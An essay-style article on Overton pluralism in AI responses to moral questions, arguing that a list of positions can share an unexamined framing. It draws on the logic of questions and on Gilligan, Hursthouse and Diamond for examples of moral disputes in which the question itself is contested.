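# Overton pluralism and shared framing: can AI answers vary how a moral question is posed?

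## What Overton pluralism is, and what counts as a framing

Overton pluralism is a proposed standard for how an AI system should answer a question on which reasonable people disagree. A system meets the standard if it sets out every reasonable answer, or combines them in one response, rather than picking one and defending it. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed the standard in *Position*, a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, their term for building AI systems that can represent many human values and perspectives instead of an average of them.

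### From a range of policies to a set of answers

Overton pluralism takes its name from an idea in American politics. In the mid-1990s Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed an explanation of why politicians back some policies and not others. His colleague Lehman (2010) explains it in *The Overton Window* by arranging all the policies on a topic from less free to more free, meaning from more government intervention to less. At any one time, officeholders believe they can support a certain range of neighbouring policies and survive the next election. The range moves, grows and shrinks as society changes, and politicians mostly follow it. Overton called it a window of political possibilities, according to the Mackinac Center's *Larry Reed and Joe Lehman on the Overton Window and Joe Overton*, and he made a cardboard mock-up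 of a brochure with a sliding window in it. His colleagues named the idea after him.

Sorensen and colleagues extended Overton's window from policies to answers to any question. An answer belongs in their window if it is reasonable, regardless of whether a politician could safely support it. They also dropped Overton's scale, which placed every policy on a single line according to how much government intervention it called for. Their window is a set of answers with no such line, so the answers could in principle be about quite different things.

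The definitions start from a query *x* and the possible answers to it, *y*.

- A correct answer is one that someone can verify conclusively, or one that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept.
- A reasonable answer is one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one that significant swaths of the population would accept. Developers may add restrictions of their own, for safety for example.
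- The Overton window of *x* is the set of all reasonable answers to it: $W(x) = \{y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid (x,y) \in \mathcal{R}\}$, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of question-and-answer pairs in which the answer is reasonable.
- A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in the window or synthesizes them in one text. A response that picks a single answer from the window fails, and so does one that presents an answer from outside it.
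- A model $\mathcal{M}$ is Overton-pluralistic if it responds in this way to queries generally, so that $\mathcal{M}(x) = W(x)$.

Under the definition of a reasonable answer, an answer can enter the window because of evidence that few people know about, or because it is popular, even if no evidence supports it. For moral questions, where people disagree even about what would count as evidence, entry will probably depend mostly on popularity. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, clustering the responses and then filtering them, perhaps with a minimum level of support, but they do not say what the minimum should be.

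They also define two other ways for a model to be pluralistic. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective its user or developer has told it to adopt. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does.

The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic response presents three options: expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access. A steerable system, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, explains and follows that priority. A distributional system gives the three answers 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, if those (invented) figures match the shares of each view among the people it represents. The example is only a sketch,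 but its three options fall along a line, much as Overton's policies did. They leave out the view of a resident who thinks the real issue is whether city hall or the street's own residents should decide.

Overton pluralism is also the least studied of the three kinds, at least by Wu and Bodhwani's count. They sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism each studied and the population it measured success against, which gave 38 entries. Four of these entries concern Overton pluralism, and all four measure success against a general population. They found no eligible work on an Overton window specific to a country or a subgroup.

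### Why anyone would want it

Sorensen and colleagues first argue that when a question has several reasonable answers and a model gives only one, its choice may be idiosyncratic or biased. Their main example is advice, which language models often give confidently but inconsistently, and which affects what users go on to think. A response that contains several conflicting judgments should push the user to deliberate. They also hope such responses could help with scalable oversight, which means helping people check AI outputs that they would struggle to assess alone.

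The idea responds to a problem with how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses, and training pushes the model toward the ones they like. This fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among the raters as noise. Sorensen and colleagues think the disagreement is information worth keeping, and they add that many modern societies value accepting competing perspectives for its own sake.

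The argument about deliberation is the most relevant of these to framing. If a list is meant to make a reader think a question through, it matters whether the list gives her several ways of thinking about it or only several conclusions.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the window is hard to define, that expert judges are hard to recruit at scale, and that no form of pluralism is completely neutral, though they consider pluralism fairer than the alternative. They also expect false balance if developers define the window badly. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a taxonomy of bias in journalism, describes false balance as presenting opposing viewpoints as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. It treats this as a problem mainly for matters of fact, and less so for matters of opinion. On that account, giving equal room to the claim that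 cows feel no pain would be false balance, while giving equal room to two theories of animal rights might not be. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, which they concede the models of 2024 did poorly. It is less clear what the remedy would be when a response lists framings instead of answers.

### Verdicts, positions and framings

The word "answer" covers several things that need separate names. A verdict is the conclusion an answer reaches, such as "it is wrong" or "it is permissible". A position is a verdict together with the main reason for it. A framing is the way someone poses a moral question: what she takes it to be about, which concepts she uses, and what she assumes before any answer comes up. (Psychologists often use "framing" more narrowly, for describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. A moral framing in the present sense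 goes deeper than wording, and two people can use identical words and still have different questions in mind.)

Suppose a user asks "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and the model replies with four positions:

- It is wrong, because animals suffer.
- It is wrong, because animals have rights.
- It is permissible, because only persons have full moral status.
- It is permissible if the animal lives well and dies without pain.

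A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and a "person" in this debate is a being with capacities such as reason and self-awareness. The four positions listed reach conflicting verdicts for different reasons, and none is included merely to look foolish. A vegan campaigner and a cattle farmer could each find something to agree with. But all four positions fit the same template.

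| Position | Feature that matters | Claim the feature supports | Does eating meat violate the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | The capacity to feel pain | A claim against being hurt | Yes, given how farms treat animals |
| Rights | Being a creature with a life of its own | A right against use and killing | Yes, however kind the farmer |
| Personhood | Personhood, which animals lack | None strong enough to rule out killing for food | No |
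| Good life | The capacity to feel pain | A claim to a decent life and a painless death | Not if the farmer provides both |

All four positions answer the question of which features of animals give them claims on us. They differ over which feature matters, or over how strong the resulting claim is. The suffering position and the good-life position rely on the same feature, and differ largely over whether real farms could ever be good enough. Positions have a "shared framing" when they all answer the same underlying question and rest on the same assumptions. Here, the assumptions include that the ethics of eating an animal depends on facts about the animal, and that those facts matter by giving it a claim that people respect or violate.

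Many people approach eating meat through concerns that need not begin with a cow's capacities. One person may want to know how the habit affects the eater's character, another may want to know what a religious law requires of her household, and a third may worry about how much land a country uses for cattle. The philosopher Cora Diamond went further and objected to starting from such capacities at all.

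The definition of the window admits at least some of these people's views. If significant swaths of the population think eating meat is wrong because of what cattle do to the climate, then that position is reasonable by definition and a complete response has to include it. To that extent, a shared framing results from an incomplete list of answers, and adding the missing ones fixes it. Views that reject the question are harder to include. $W(x)$ is a set of answers to *x*, and a reply that replaces *x* with another question has no obvious place in that set. Formal theories of questions make this difficulty precise.

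A response can also score well without varying the framing. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the definition into a measure called coverage, the share of the viewpoints in the window that a response represents. The study found six viewpoints among its American participants on the question "Should the government impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment ..." A response that represented two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the measure weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The same response could then score about 0.66, because 61 percent of participants held one of the two viewpoints and about 5 percent held the other. But the question already sets regulation against a constitutional right, and a response could score 1.0 without examining that contrast if it was built into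 all six viewpoints.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted the coverage measure to clinical dilemmas and built the window for each case out of four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In a case about a psychiatric hold, beneficence and non-maleficence favour one recommendation, and autonomy and justice favour the other. A response counts as pluralistic if it discusses values on both sides before it commits to a choice. Mean coverage was high, at 0.86, which is good evidence that models weigh both sides of a dilemma as it is laid out by principlism, the school of medical ethics built on those four values. But the score cannot show whether models ever consider the case in other terms, such as a family's duty toward one of its own, because it counts only the four values.

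People who work on these systems have noticed the issue. Poole-Dayan and colleagues mention that models discussing free speech may favour American legal framings and neglect other democratic traditions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that even apparently neutral responses can carry hidden framing biases. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) is the bluntest, arguing that a model answering an open-ended question has already made conceptual decisions on the user's behalf, and that the user cannot see them. But only measurement can show how often models' moral answers share a framing.

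The problem is whether an AI system can vary how it poses a moral question as well as how it answers, and whether it should. There is a decent case for keeping the user's framing, since she asked a particular question and positions that address the same question are easy to compare. Replies to five different questions might leave her with no idea what the disagreement is. But a varied list can look complete when all its positions share one framing. A reader who sees four conflicting positions on eating meat has some reason to think she has seen the whole dispute, and a fifth and sixth from the same framing would only make her surer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the people whose ratings train and test these systems cannot choose a viewpoint nobody offered them, so a dataset can have very diverse participants and still let them express only a narrow range of opinions. A reader of the finished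 answer is similarly limited to the viewpoints it presents. Three designs might do better than a longer list: answering in a moral tradition's own idiom, with its concepts, authorities and forms of argument; changing the structure of the response, for instance from a list to a dialogue, a story or a sequence of questions; and offering the user alternative framings of the question.

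## How a question limits the answers that can be listed

Since the 1950s, logicians and linguists have studied what a question is and what counts as an answer. Many of their theories identify a question with the set of its possible answers, or with something close to it. $W(x)$ is also a set of answers to a question, so these theories can help us work out which replies fit into it.

### Questions, answers and corrections

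The philosopher C. L. Hamblin proposed three postulates in 1958, which Groenendijk and Stokhof, in *Questions*, a handbook chapter on the subject, take as their starting point:

- An answer to a question is a statement.
- The possible answers exclude one another, and together they cover every possibility.
- To know what a question means is to know what counts as an answer to it.

On this picture, a question is a partition. It divides the possibilities into cells so that each possibility falls into exactly one. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, gives an example in which Alice and Grace are the only people Mary could have invited. "Who did Mary invite?" then has four cells: both, Alice only, Grace only, and nobody. A complete answer picks out one cell. A partial answer, such as "Mary didn't invite Grace", rules out at least one cell and may leave several open.

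Hamblin's later theory, from 1973, equated a question with a set of possible answers that need not exclude one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* objects that the theory gives no clear criterion for which answers belong in the set. Asked who is coming to dinner, people might reply "Paul is coming", "only Paul and Nina are coming" or "I don't know". Hamblin's theory includes only the first of these, and it is hard to see why.

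Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel defined answers more strictly in their 1976 book on the logic of questions. A direct answer, they wrote, "completely, but just completely, answers the question," though it need not be true. In their definition, a question presupposes a statement if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. The reply "The meeting did not take place" denies that presupposition, so it is a corrective answer. Belnap and Steel did not count corrective answers as direct ones, and most theorists agree.

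A corrective answer, which denies the question's presupposition, still needs a place in the partition. Groenendijk and Stokhof describe two options: give it a specially marked cell for the possibilities in which the presupposition fails, or do without presuppositions and treat the denial as one more answer. Whether an Overton window can contain a reframing depends on much the same choice.

*Hamblins zweites Fragen-Postulat aus inferentialistischer Sicht* (2014) proposes, more radically, that the propositional content of a question is its presuppositions and that people can understand a question to different degrees. On that view, a person might know every word of "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and still only partly understand what the speaker is asking.

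### The partition behind the meat list

"Is it wrong to eat meat?" has two cells, wrong and not wrong. The possibilities here are moral ones, which Groenendijk and Stokhof's definitions allow because they need no assumptions about what the possibilities are. The suffering and rights positions fall into the first cell and the personhood position into the second. The good-life position does not fall into either on its own. "It is permissible if the animal lives well and dies without pain" could be true even if all the meat in the shops is wrong to eat, so to place this position in a cell we also need to know how farmers treat their animals. Roberts allows for this by counting whatever a reply entails together with the common ground, which is everything the speakers treat as agreed.

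Those two cells record only verdicts. The reasons in the four positions answer a further question, which can be labelled *s*:

> Which features of an animal settle whether we may eat it, through the claims they give it or fail to give it?

To keep the partition small, we use only the three features in the list. Let $p_1$ be the statement that the capacity to feel pain settles the matter in this way, $p_2$ the statement that being a creature with a life of its own does, and $p_3$ the statement that being or not being a person does. Each statement is true or false, so *s* has $2^3 = 8$ cells.

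| Position | $p_1$ (pain) | $p_2$ (a life of its own) | $p_3$ (personhood) | Cells left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | True | Open | Open | 4 |
| Rights | Open | True | Open | 4 |
| Personhood | False | False | True | 1 |
| Good life | True | False | Open | 2 |

Only the personhood position is a complete answer to *s*, and the other three are partial. The good-life position makes $p_2$ false because it allows a painless killing. The suffering position leaves $p_2$ open because a person who objects to the pain may or may not object to the killing. No cell is compatible with all four positions, so they can't all be right, but all four rule out the cell in which $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are all false.

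Some people in that cell would name a fourth feature, such as intelligence. Adding it doubles the number of cells to 16 and moves these people out of the excluded one. However many features we add, one cell remains where no feature of the animal determines whether we may eat it, so the presupposition of *s* fails there. That cell includes the person from the previous section who wants to know what a religious law requires of her household and the one who worries about how much land a country uses for cattle. Both could answer the user's question directly by saying that eating meat is wrong, but they can give only a corrective answer to *s*, that something other than the animal's features determines whether we may eat it.

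So the user's question does not commit anyone to *s*. Under a definition Roberts adapts from Groenendijk and Stokhof, one question entails another if every complete answer to the first also completely answers the second. "What do you like?" entails "What food do you like?", which makes the second a subquestion of the first. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" does not entail *s*, because a person told only "yes" does not learn which features matter. A yes-or-no question has two cells, so it entails only the question with the same two cells and the trivial question with a single cell. Any discussion of reasons will therefore involve questions that the user did not strictly ask.

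Speakers reach these further questions through background assumptions. In Roberts's example, someone asks what kinds of seafood John will eat, and someone else asks, "Isn't John allergic to clams?" The first question does not entail the second, since John might avoid clams for some other reason. The exchange makes sense because the speakers assume that people don't eat what they are allergic to and have silently taken up a bridging question about what reasons John would have for not eating clams. Another reason Roberts gives is that John might keep kosher. If somebody mentions that he does, the speakers can drop the allergy question, because they already know he won't eat clams.

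The meat list works similarly. Its bridging question is what reasons there could be against eating meat, and its background assumption is that the reasons consist of claims that animals have because of their features. Given that assumption, answers to *s* help to answer the user. Wiśniewski, who studies how one question leads to another, includes a related condition in his logic. Each direct answer to the later question must be potentially useful for answering the earlier one, given certain stated premises. Most of the framing of the meat list is in the premises. For anyone who accepts them, "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and "Does eating meat violate a claim that animals have on us?" divide the possibilities in exactly the same way, so moving from one to the other won't feel like a step.

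Roberts also says that when a speaker relies on a question nobody has asked, the other participants, if they don't object, act as though they had agreed to discuss it all along. Linguists call this accommodation, a term from the philosopher David Lewis. Once the participants have accepted the question, they are committed to it until they answer it or find that they can't, and remarks that don't bear on it sound like non sequiturs. If people read a list the way they follow a conversation, a reader of the four positions has probably accommodated *s* by the end of the second. A fifth position, that meat is wrong for this household because its religious law forbids it, could then look like a change of subject, even though it answers what the user asked.

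In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory of why-questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, asking for a reason already restricts the answers in the same way. He treats a why-question as a triple $\langle P, X, R\rangle$, where $P$ is the statement to explain, $X$ is a contrast class of alternatives to $P$ that the speaker has in mind, and $R$ is a relation of relevance, supplied by context, that determines what kind of thing can serve as a reason. Asking why birds fly south for the winter when mammals do not is different from asking why they fly south and not west. Similarly, one can ask why it is wrong for people to eat meat when it isn't wrong for wolves, or why it is wrong to eat meat when it isn't wrong to wear wool. The four positions on meat share a relation $R$ under which only a feature of the animal, with its associated claim, counts as a reason. Van Fraassen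 built the theory for scientific explanation, though he says that why-questions can also request justifications. He also thinks that we should reject a why-question when nothing stands in the relation $R$ to it. A person who thinks an animal's features are irrelevant is in roughly that situation.

### When a shared question is a defect

These pieces give an exact definition of a shared framing. Let *x* be the user's question and *L* a list of positions on it. *L* has a shared framing if there is a question *s*, with presupposition $\pi$, such that:

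1. every position in *L* answers *s* at least partially and accepts $\pi$; and
2. *x* does not force *s*, meaning that someone can answer *x* directly while rejecting $\pi$.

The meat list meets both conditions. If the user had asked "Which capacities of a cow give it a right not to be eaten?", the assumption that capacities ground such a right would not meet the second condition, because the user would have supplied that framing herself.

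An obvious objection is that the positions on any list share some question. Even if a list mixes positions on pain, religious law and land use, we can ask which of them is right. Every position on the list answers that question and accepts its presupposition that at least one of them is right. The user's question does not force that presupposition, so the mixed list also meets both conditions for a shared framing.

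The objection is correct, so sharing a question can't be a fault in itself. It is a fault when a substantial group of reasonable people would reject the question, meaning that they would deny its presupposition instead of choosing among its answers. Nearly everyone who discusses the ethics of meat would accept the question "Does anything count for or against eating it?", so a list whose positions share only that question loses nothing. But plenty of people would reject *s*. Anyone whose rules about food come from religious law has grounds to reject it, and so does anyone whose only concern is the land.

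The criterion must require *s*, the shared question, to ask about a kind of thing, such as features, rules or effects, and to allow everything of that kind as an answer. If *s* could be "Which of these four positions is right?", anyone with a fifth position would reject it. Every omission from a list would then count as shared framing, and the criterion would no longer distinguish the two. Roberts's semantics has a similar device, in which "who" ranges over people and "what" over everything else. "Which features" likewise ranges over all features, listed or not, so a person who thinks intelligence is decisive accepts *s* even though the list omits her answer. A person who looks to religious law does not accept *s*, and adding more features to the list would not change that.

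"Substantial" and "reasonable" are still vague, as they were in the definition of the window. A developer could use the same minimum level of support for rejections as for answers. The test would then depend on the population, as the window does. The meat list might have no defect for a seminar of philosophers who all work on moral status, but a serious one for a country where most people's food rules are religious.

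Rejections are hard to count because the cell in which no feature settles the matter holds very different people. It includes both a woman who keeps a religious law and a man who thinks nothing could make a meal wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same weakness in partition theories, using the question "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The reply "Ann isn't coming" removes the issue without resolving it as the speaker intended, but a basic partition theory presumably has to treat it as an ordinary true answer. A survey with a box for "none of these features" would likewise group the woman with the man, so it would need a follow-up question about why they ticked it.

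### Two readings of the Overton window

A longer list can include the views of people who reject *s*, because they can still answer *x* directly, but it may be unable to include the views of people who reject *x* itself.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues' question about stricter gun control or broad Second Amendment rights is an alternative question, like "Is Ann coming, or Bill?" It allows only two direct answers, one for each alternative. Someone who replies "both" or "neither" is instead denying that exactly one of the two is correct. For example, someone who thinks the government can tighten background checks while protecting broad rights has to correct the question before she can state her view. People who reject the framing of a yes-or-no question are harder to notice, because they can still be counted under one of its answers. Someone who thinks "wrong" is an unsuitable concept for eating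 meat can always be counted under "not wrong", alongside the cattle farmer.

$W(x)$ can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the window $W_N(x)$ contains only the reasonable direct answers to *x*, so a response can omit every reframing of *x* and still be Overton-pluralistic. On the broad reading, the window $W_B(x)$ contains every reasonable reply to *x*, including any reframing that enough people would endorse. A response that omits such a reframing then fails the standard, just as it would if it omitted a popular verdict. Since $W_N(x) \subseteq W_B(x)$, the dispute is over the replies in $W_B(x)$ that are not in $W_N(x)$.

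Sorensen and colleagues' wording gives some support to each reading. Their formal definitions use the phrase "possible answers *y*", which suggests the narrow reading. They test whether an answer is reasonable by evidence and agreement, which apply most easily to claims. One scoring method they suggest detects which answers a response contains by using an entailment model, a program that judges whether one text follows from another.

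But a corrective answer, such as "That is a false choice," is also a claim. Evidence can support it, significant swaths of a population can agree with it, and a longer text can entail it, so it would pass even the tests that look narrowest. A reply that makes no claim, such as a question put back to the user, would fail them, but a speaker can easily avoid this by rephrasing "Who should decide this?" as "The real issue is who should decide this."

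Some details in Sorensen and colleagues' paper support the broad reading. They introduce *y* as a "response" before they call it an answer, and they mention the many "types (or modes) of answers" that a model can produce. Both phrases are weak evidence, and "modes" may only be the statistical term for the peaks of a distribution. Sorensen and colleagues also say that the query-and-response framework could extend to actions and images, and an image is not naturally a direct answer to anything. They list mathematical proof writing as an application, where a user might want "multiple approaches". All correct proofs of a theorem reach the same conclusion, so the answers must differ in something other than their verdicts, although they all still accept the theorem as the thing to prove.

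The best evidence for the broad reading is Sorensen and colleagues' proposal to build the window from a survey. If the survey lets people write freely, some will write that the question is badly posed. If enough do, their answers will form a cluster. The narrow reading would need an extra rule for discarding that cluster, which the proposal does not include.

Their reasons for wanting Overton pluralism support the same conclusion, since a reader can hardly deliberate well about a false choice if nobody tells her that some people consider it false. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) similarly notes that, in ordinary dialogue, when a question has controversial assumptions built into it, a fitting answer may have to be indirect.

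On balance, the text better supports a window that includes answers correcting the question, as long as the speaker states them as claims. On that reading, a model's response that omits a popular reframing fails to meet the definition. A developer could still adopt the narrow reading, which includes only direct answers, because those are much easier to extract and count.

The broad reading needs a limit, or "I don't know" and a change of subject would count as replies too. Roberts's rule of relevance is too strict. It requires every assertion to answer the question under discussion at least partially, which seems to rule out a remark that the question is a bad one, although Roberts accepts that people can refuse a question. *Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives* argues that the rule makes false predictions about metadiscursives, a class of utterances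 whose name suggests they are remarks about the conversation itself. A workable limit would be to admit a reply only if it answers *x* directly or denies something that *x* presupposes, which would exclude "I don't know".

The definition is also unclear about how far a response must follow a reframing. If a reasonable reply to *x* is that people should be asking *x′*, the response must include that reply, but the definition does not specify whether it must also present $W(x')$, the whole window of the new question. Doing so for several reframings would make the answer very long.

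A list that mixes answers to different questions can also mislead. D'Oro, writing about the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, describes the misunderstandings that arise when people think answers to questions with different presuppositions conflict. A person could consistently hold both "It is permissible, because only persons have full moral status" and "It is wrong for us, because our law forbids it", which look like opposite verdicts, if the first is about what animals are owed and the second is about what her community has promised. A response that lists both would have to state which question each one answers.

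## Moral disputes in which the question itself is contested

Replies that correct a question are logically possible, but that doesn't show that people's moral disagreements ever take that form. Philosophers and psychologists have described several disagreements that seem to. In a psychologist's interview about theft, and in debates over abortion, meat and the nature of moral judgment, someone declined to answer the question everyone else was answering and asked a different one. These cases also let us check whether a list of positions could have included the dissenter's.

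### Amy, Jake and the stolen drug

In the Heinz dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying and he cannot afford the drug that would save her. The druggist refuses to lower his price. Should Heinz steal the drug? The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg devised this and similar dilemmas to measure moral development. An interviewer asks for a verdict, then varies the details to bring out the reasoning behind it. Kohlberg sorted that reasoning into six stages, which run from fairness as a matter of one's own needs, through a society's shared conventions, to principles of equality and reciprocity.

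The question sets a life against property and the law, so the obvious positions are that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money, that he should not, because theft is illegal, or that he should steal it and accept the punishment.

Gilligan (2005), in *Images of Relationship*, a reprinted chapter of her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, compares how two eleven-year-olds from the same class responded to the Heinz dilemma. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug, because the druggist could get his thousand dollars later from someone else but Heinz couldn't get his wife back. He thought of the dilemma as "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy said that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug and that his wife shouldn't die either. She thought he could borrow the money, and that he and the druggist should talk it out. If he stole, she said, he might go to jail, and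 then his wife might get sicker with nobody to fetch more of the drug. Amy grew less sure of herself as the interviewer kept repeating the questions. On Kohlberg's scale, Jake's answers were a mixture of stages three and four, and Amy's were a full stage lower, a mixture of two and three.

Gilligan attributes Amy's low score to her answering a different question. The interviewer asked whether Heinz *should* steal the drug, meaning whether he should act at all. Amy assumed he had to act and considered whether he should *steal* the drug or do something else. In van Fraassen's terms, the two children had different contrast classes. Jake compared stealing with letting the wife die, while Amy compared it with a loan, a promise to pay later and a longer conversation.

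Amy's question makes the druggist much more important. Jake sees him as an owner whose claim loses to a stronger one. For Amy, the druggist has a drug that would keep the wife alive and is failing to respond to her, so the task is to make him see her condition or to find somebody else who will help.

One could fairly object that Amy was refusing to do the puzzle. In Kohlberg's usual wording, Heinz has already tried to borrow the money and has asked to pay later, so the dilemma rules out most of what she suggests. If there is no alternative to theft, "What should Heinz do about his wife's need?" has the same two answers as "Should Heinz steal the drug?" Amy's question is only worth asking if he has other options. In real life people often do, which is a reason to take her seriously as a moral thinker even if she was a poor subject for the test.

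Gilligan's book is better known for a claim about sex differences. She distinguished a justice orientation, concerned with rights and fair rules, from a care orientation, concerned with relationships and people's needs, and associated the second with women. Psychologists have tested two versions of this claim. The first is that women score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review and meta-analysis of 108 sets of results on that scale found very few major sex differences.

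The second version is that women and men prefer different orientations, whatever their scores. Jaffee and Hyde (2000), in *Gender differences in moral orientation*, combined the existing studies and found that women used care reasoning slightly more (*d* = −0.28) and men used justice reasoning slightly more (*d* = 0.19). *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and a negative value means women scored higher. Hyde, in *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis*, classes values from 0.11 to 0.35 as small. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen woman would use more care reasoning than a randomly chosen man about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The study features that Jaffee and Hyde examined explained only 16 percent of the variation in the care results and 17 percent in the justice results.

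So there is a difference, but it is far too small to support the idea of separate moralities for women and men. Gilligan's point about the question doesn't depend on this difference. She writes that she picked Amy to highlight a problem of interpretation, not to exemplify sex differences, and the problem would be the same if Amy had been a boy. Her evidence is a close reading of one interview, which shows that a bright child can interpret the question differently, but not how many do. The dilemma itself may matter more than who is answering. In interviews with 50 college students about three dilemmas, both sexes used both orientations widely, and the content of the dilemma strongly influenced which one they used.

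### Abortion without fetal status or women's rights

Unlike Amy, who didn't know that she had changed the question, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse deliberately changed the question asked about abortion. In *Virtue Theory and Abortion* (1991), she writes that debates about the morality of abortion usually focus on two considerations, the status of the fetus and the rights of women. These lead to the familiar positions that abortion is wrong because the fetus has a right to life, permissible because the fetus is not yet a person, or permissible because a woman has a right to decide what happens in her body.

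Hursthouse calls both considerations, in a way, fundamentally irrelevant. She works in virtue ethics, a family of theories descended from Aristotle. On her version, an action is right if and only if it is what a virtuous agent would do in the circumstances, and a virtue is a character trait that a human being needs to live well. She therefore asks whether a woman who has an abortion in her particular circumstances acts virtuously, viciously or neither, where "viciously" means showing a vice such as callousness, selfishness or cowardice.

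Hursthouse sets rights aside because people can exercise a right cruelly or selfishly. Even if a woman has every right to end her pregnancy, that doesn't settle whether she acts well in doing so. Hursthouse also sets aside the status of the fetus. A virtuous person needs true beliefs, so it seems that she would need to know what a fetus is. But Hursthouse assumes that people who have never read any philosophy can be morally wise, so moral wisdom can't depend on philosophers solving a hard problem in metaphysics. The wise person needs only the right attitude to facts that nearly everyone already knows, such as that pregnancy lasts about nine months, that it usually ends in the birth of a baby, and that this is how we all came to exist.

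To show what the usual debate leaves out, she imagines an alien anthropologist who knows nothing about human reproduction. From the hundreds of articles on fetal status, the alien would never learn that only women get pregnant, that childbirth is painful and dangerous, or that parents tend to care passionately about their children. Her own discussion includes many such facts. She points out that people who compare abortion to a haircut rarely see miscarriage the same way, and that it would be callous to tell a woman grieving one that she was making a fuss about nothing.

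Changing the question also separates cases that the usual positions group together. A woman shows no vice in having an abortion if she fears that another baby would make her a worse mother to the children she already has, or if she is worn out by childbearing or by hauling coal. But someone who ends a pregnancy because it doesn't fit her dream of a perfect family may be greedy and foolish. Men can take parenthood just as lightly, a fault that is easy to miss if the only question is whether a woman may kill a fetus. Guilt can be appropriate even when the decision to have an abortion was right, if a failing such as irresponsibility led to the pregnancy.

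Critics have replied that the question of fetal status re-enters Hursthouse's argument. She says that ending a human life is serious at any stage, and that a late abortion for shallow reasons is more shocking than an early one, which sounds like a view about what the fetus is. Kornegay (2011), in *Hursthouse's Virtue Ethics and Abortion*, calls her claim that fetal status is irrelevant puzzling. After setting out the metaphysics implied in Hursthouse's other work, Kornegay concludes that the idea of the late fetus as an actual human being is defensible, but that Hursthouse's article treats late abortions in an importantly incomplete way. *Abortion and Virtue Ethics* (2011) also objects to setting aside fetal status and women's rights, and it argues from virtue ethics for a nearly absolute prohibition on abortion, on the ground that virtue has to recognise the humanity of the fetus.

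Hursthouse has a partial answer, because she accepts that the biological facts matter and denies only that we must first derive the fetus's moral status from them. But two people who both ask her question can still disagree about that status, if one thinks a virtuous person would see the fetus as a fellow human being and the other doesn't.

Hursthouse also explicitly leaves out the law. She takes no position on whether a law against abortion might be unjust even if women have no moral right to abortion, or whether it might be impractical or inhumane. This is a serious gap for anyone who asks "Is abortion wrong?" with a coming vote in mind, since they may need exactly the two considerations she set aside.

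### What counts as something to eat

The four positions on meat all depend on an animal's features. In *Eating Meat and Eating People*, Diamond (1978) argues against starting from those features. She criticizes Peter Singer and Tom Regan, philosophers whose work had recently made animals' rights a subject of academic debate. They ask what entitles human beings to moral consideration and whether animals have it too. They argue that it can't be speech or reason, because some people with severe brain damage have neither and we don't eat them. They consider the capacity to suffer and to enjoy things a better candidate, and animals share it.

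Diamond, herself a vegetarian, calls this "a totally wrong way of beginning the discussion". She points out that we do not eat our dead, even when they died in a car accident and the meat would be first class. Nobody's right to life is at stake by then. The idea distresses people because of what eating a dead person is, so the distress can't be the basic explanation. Singer's and Regan's arguments also give a vegetarian no reason to refuse to eat a cow killed by lightning. If eating beef is supposed to be comparable to eating people, these arguments miss what stops us from eating people.

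Diamond's own question is roughly how people come to see a creature as something to eat, or as something else. She answers by describing our practices rather than listing capacities. We give a funeral to a child who lived for two days and not to a puppy, and no comparison of their abilities explains why. We name each other, and we let a pet into the house and talk to it. People who ate their pets would not have pets in our sense of the word. Singer reasons from a creature's features to its claims, and from its claims to how we should treat it. Diamond thinks that the ways we treat creatures already help to form our concepts of a human being and an animal.

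She does offer the meat-eater something to think about, the idea of a "fellow creature", which she takes from a Walter de la Mare poem about a titmouse that comes to feed and then flies off. A fellow creature is a being that is mortal, as we are, and might be company for us. The phrase brings with it ways of responding to people, such as charity, fairness, companionship and pity, and is not a biological description. It brings out differences that a theory of capacities tends to obscure. A friend of hers raises pigs, gives them quite a good life and butchers them with his children's help. She thinks this is obviously very different in some ways from buying a chicken breast in a supermarket. The idea of a fellow creature normally goes with eating animals, provided that people hunt them fairly or raise them without mistreating them, but it doesn't fit treating an animal as one stage in the production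 of meat.

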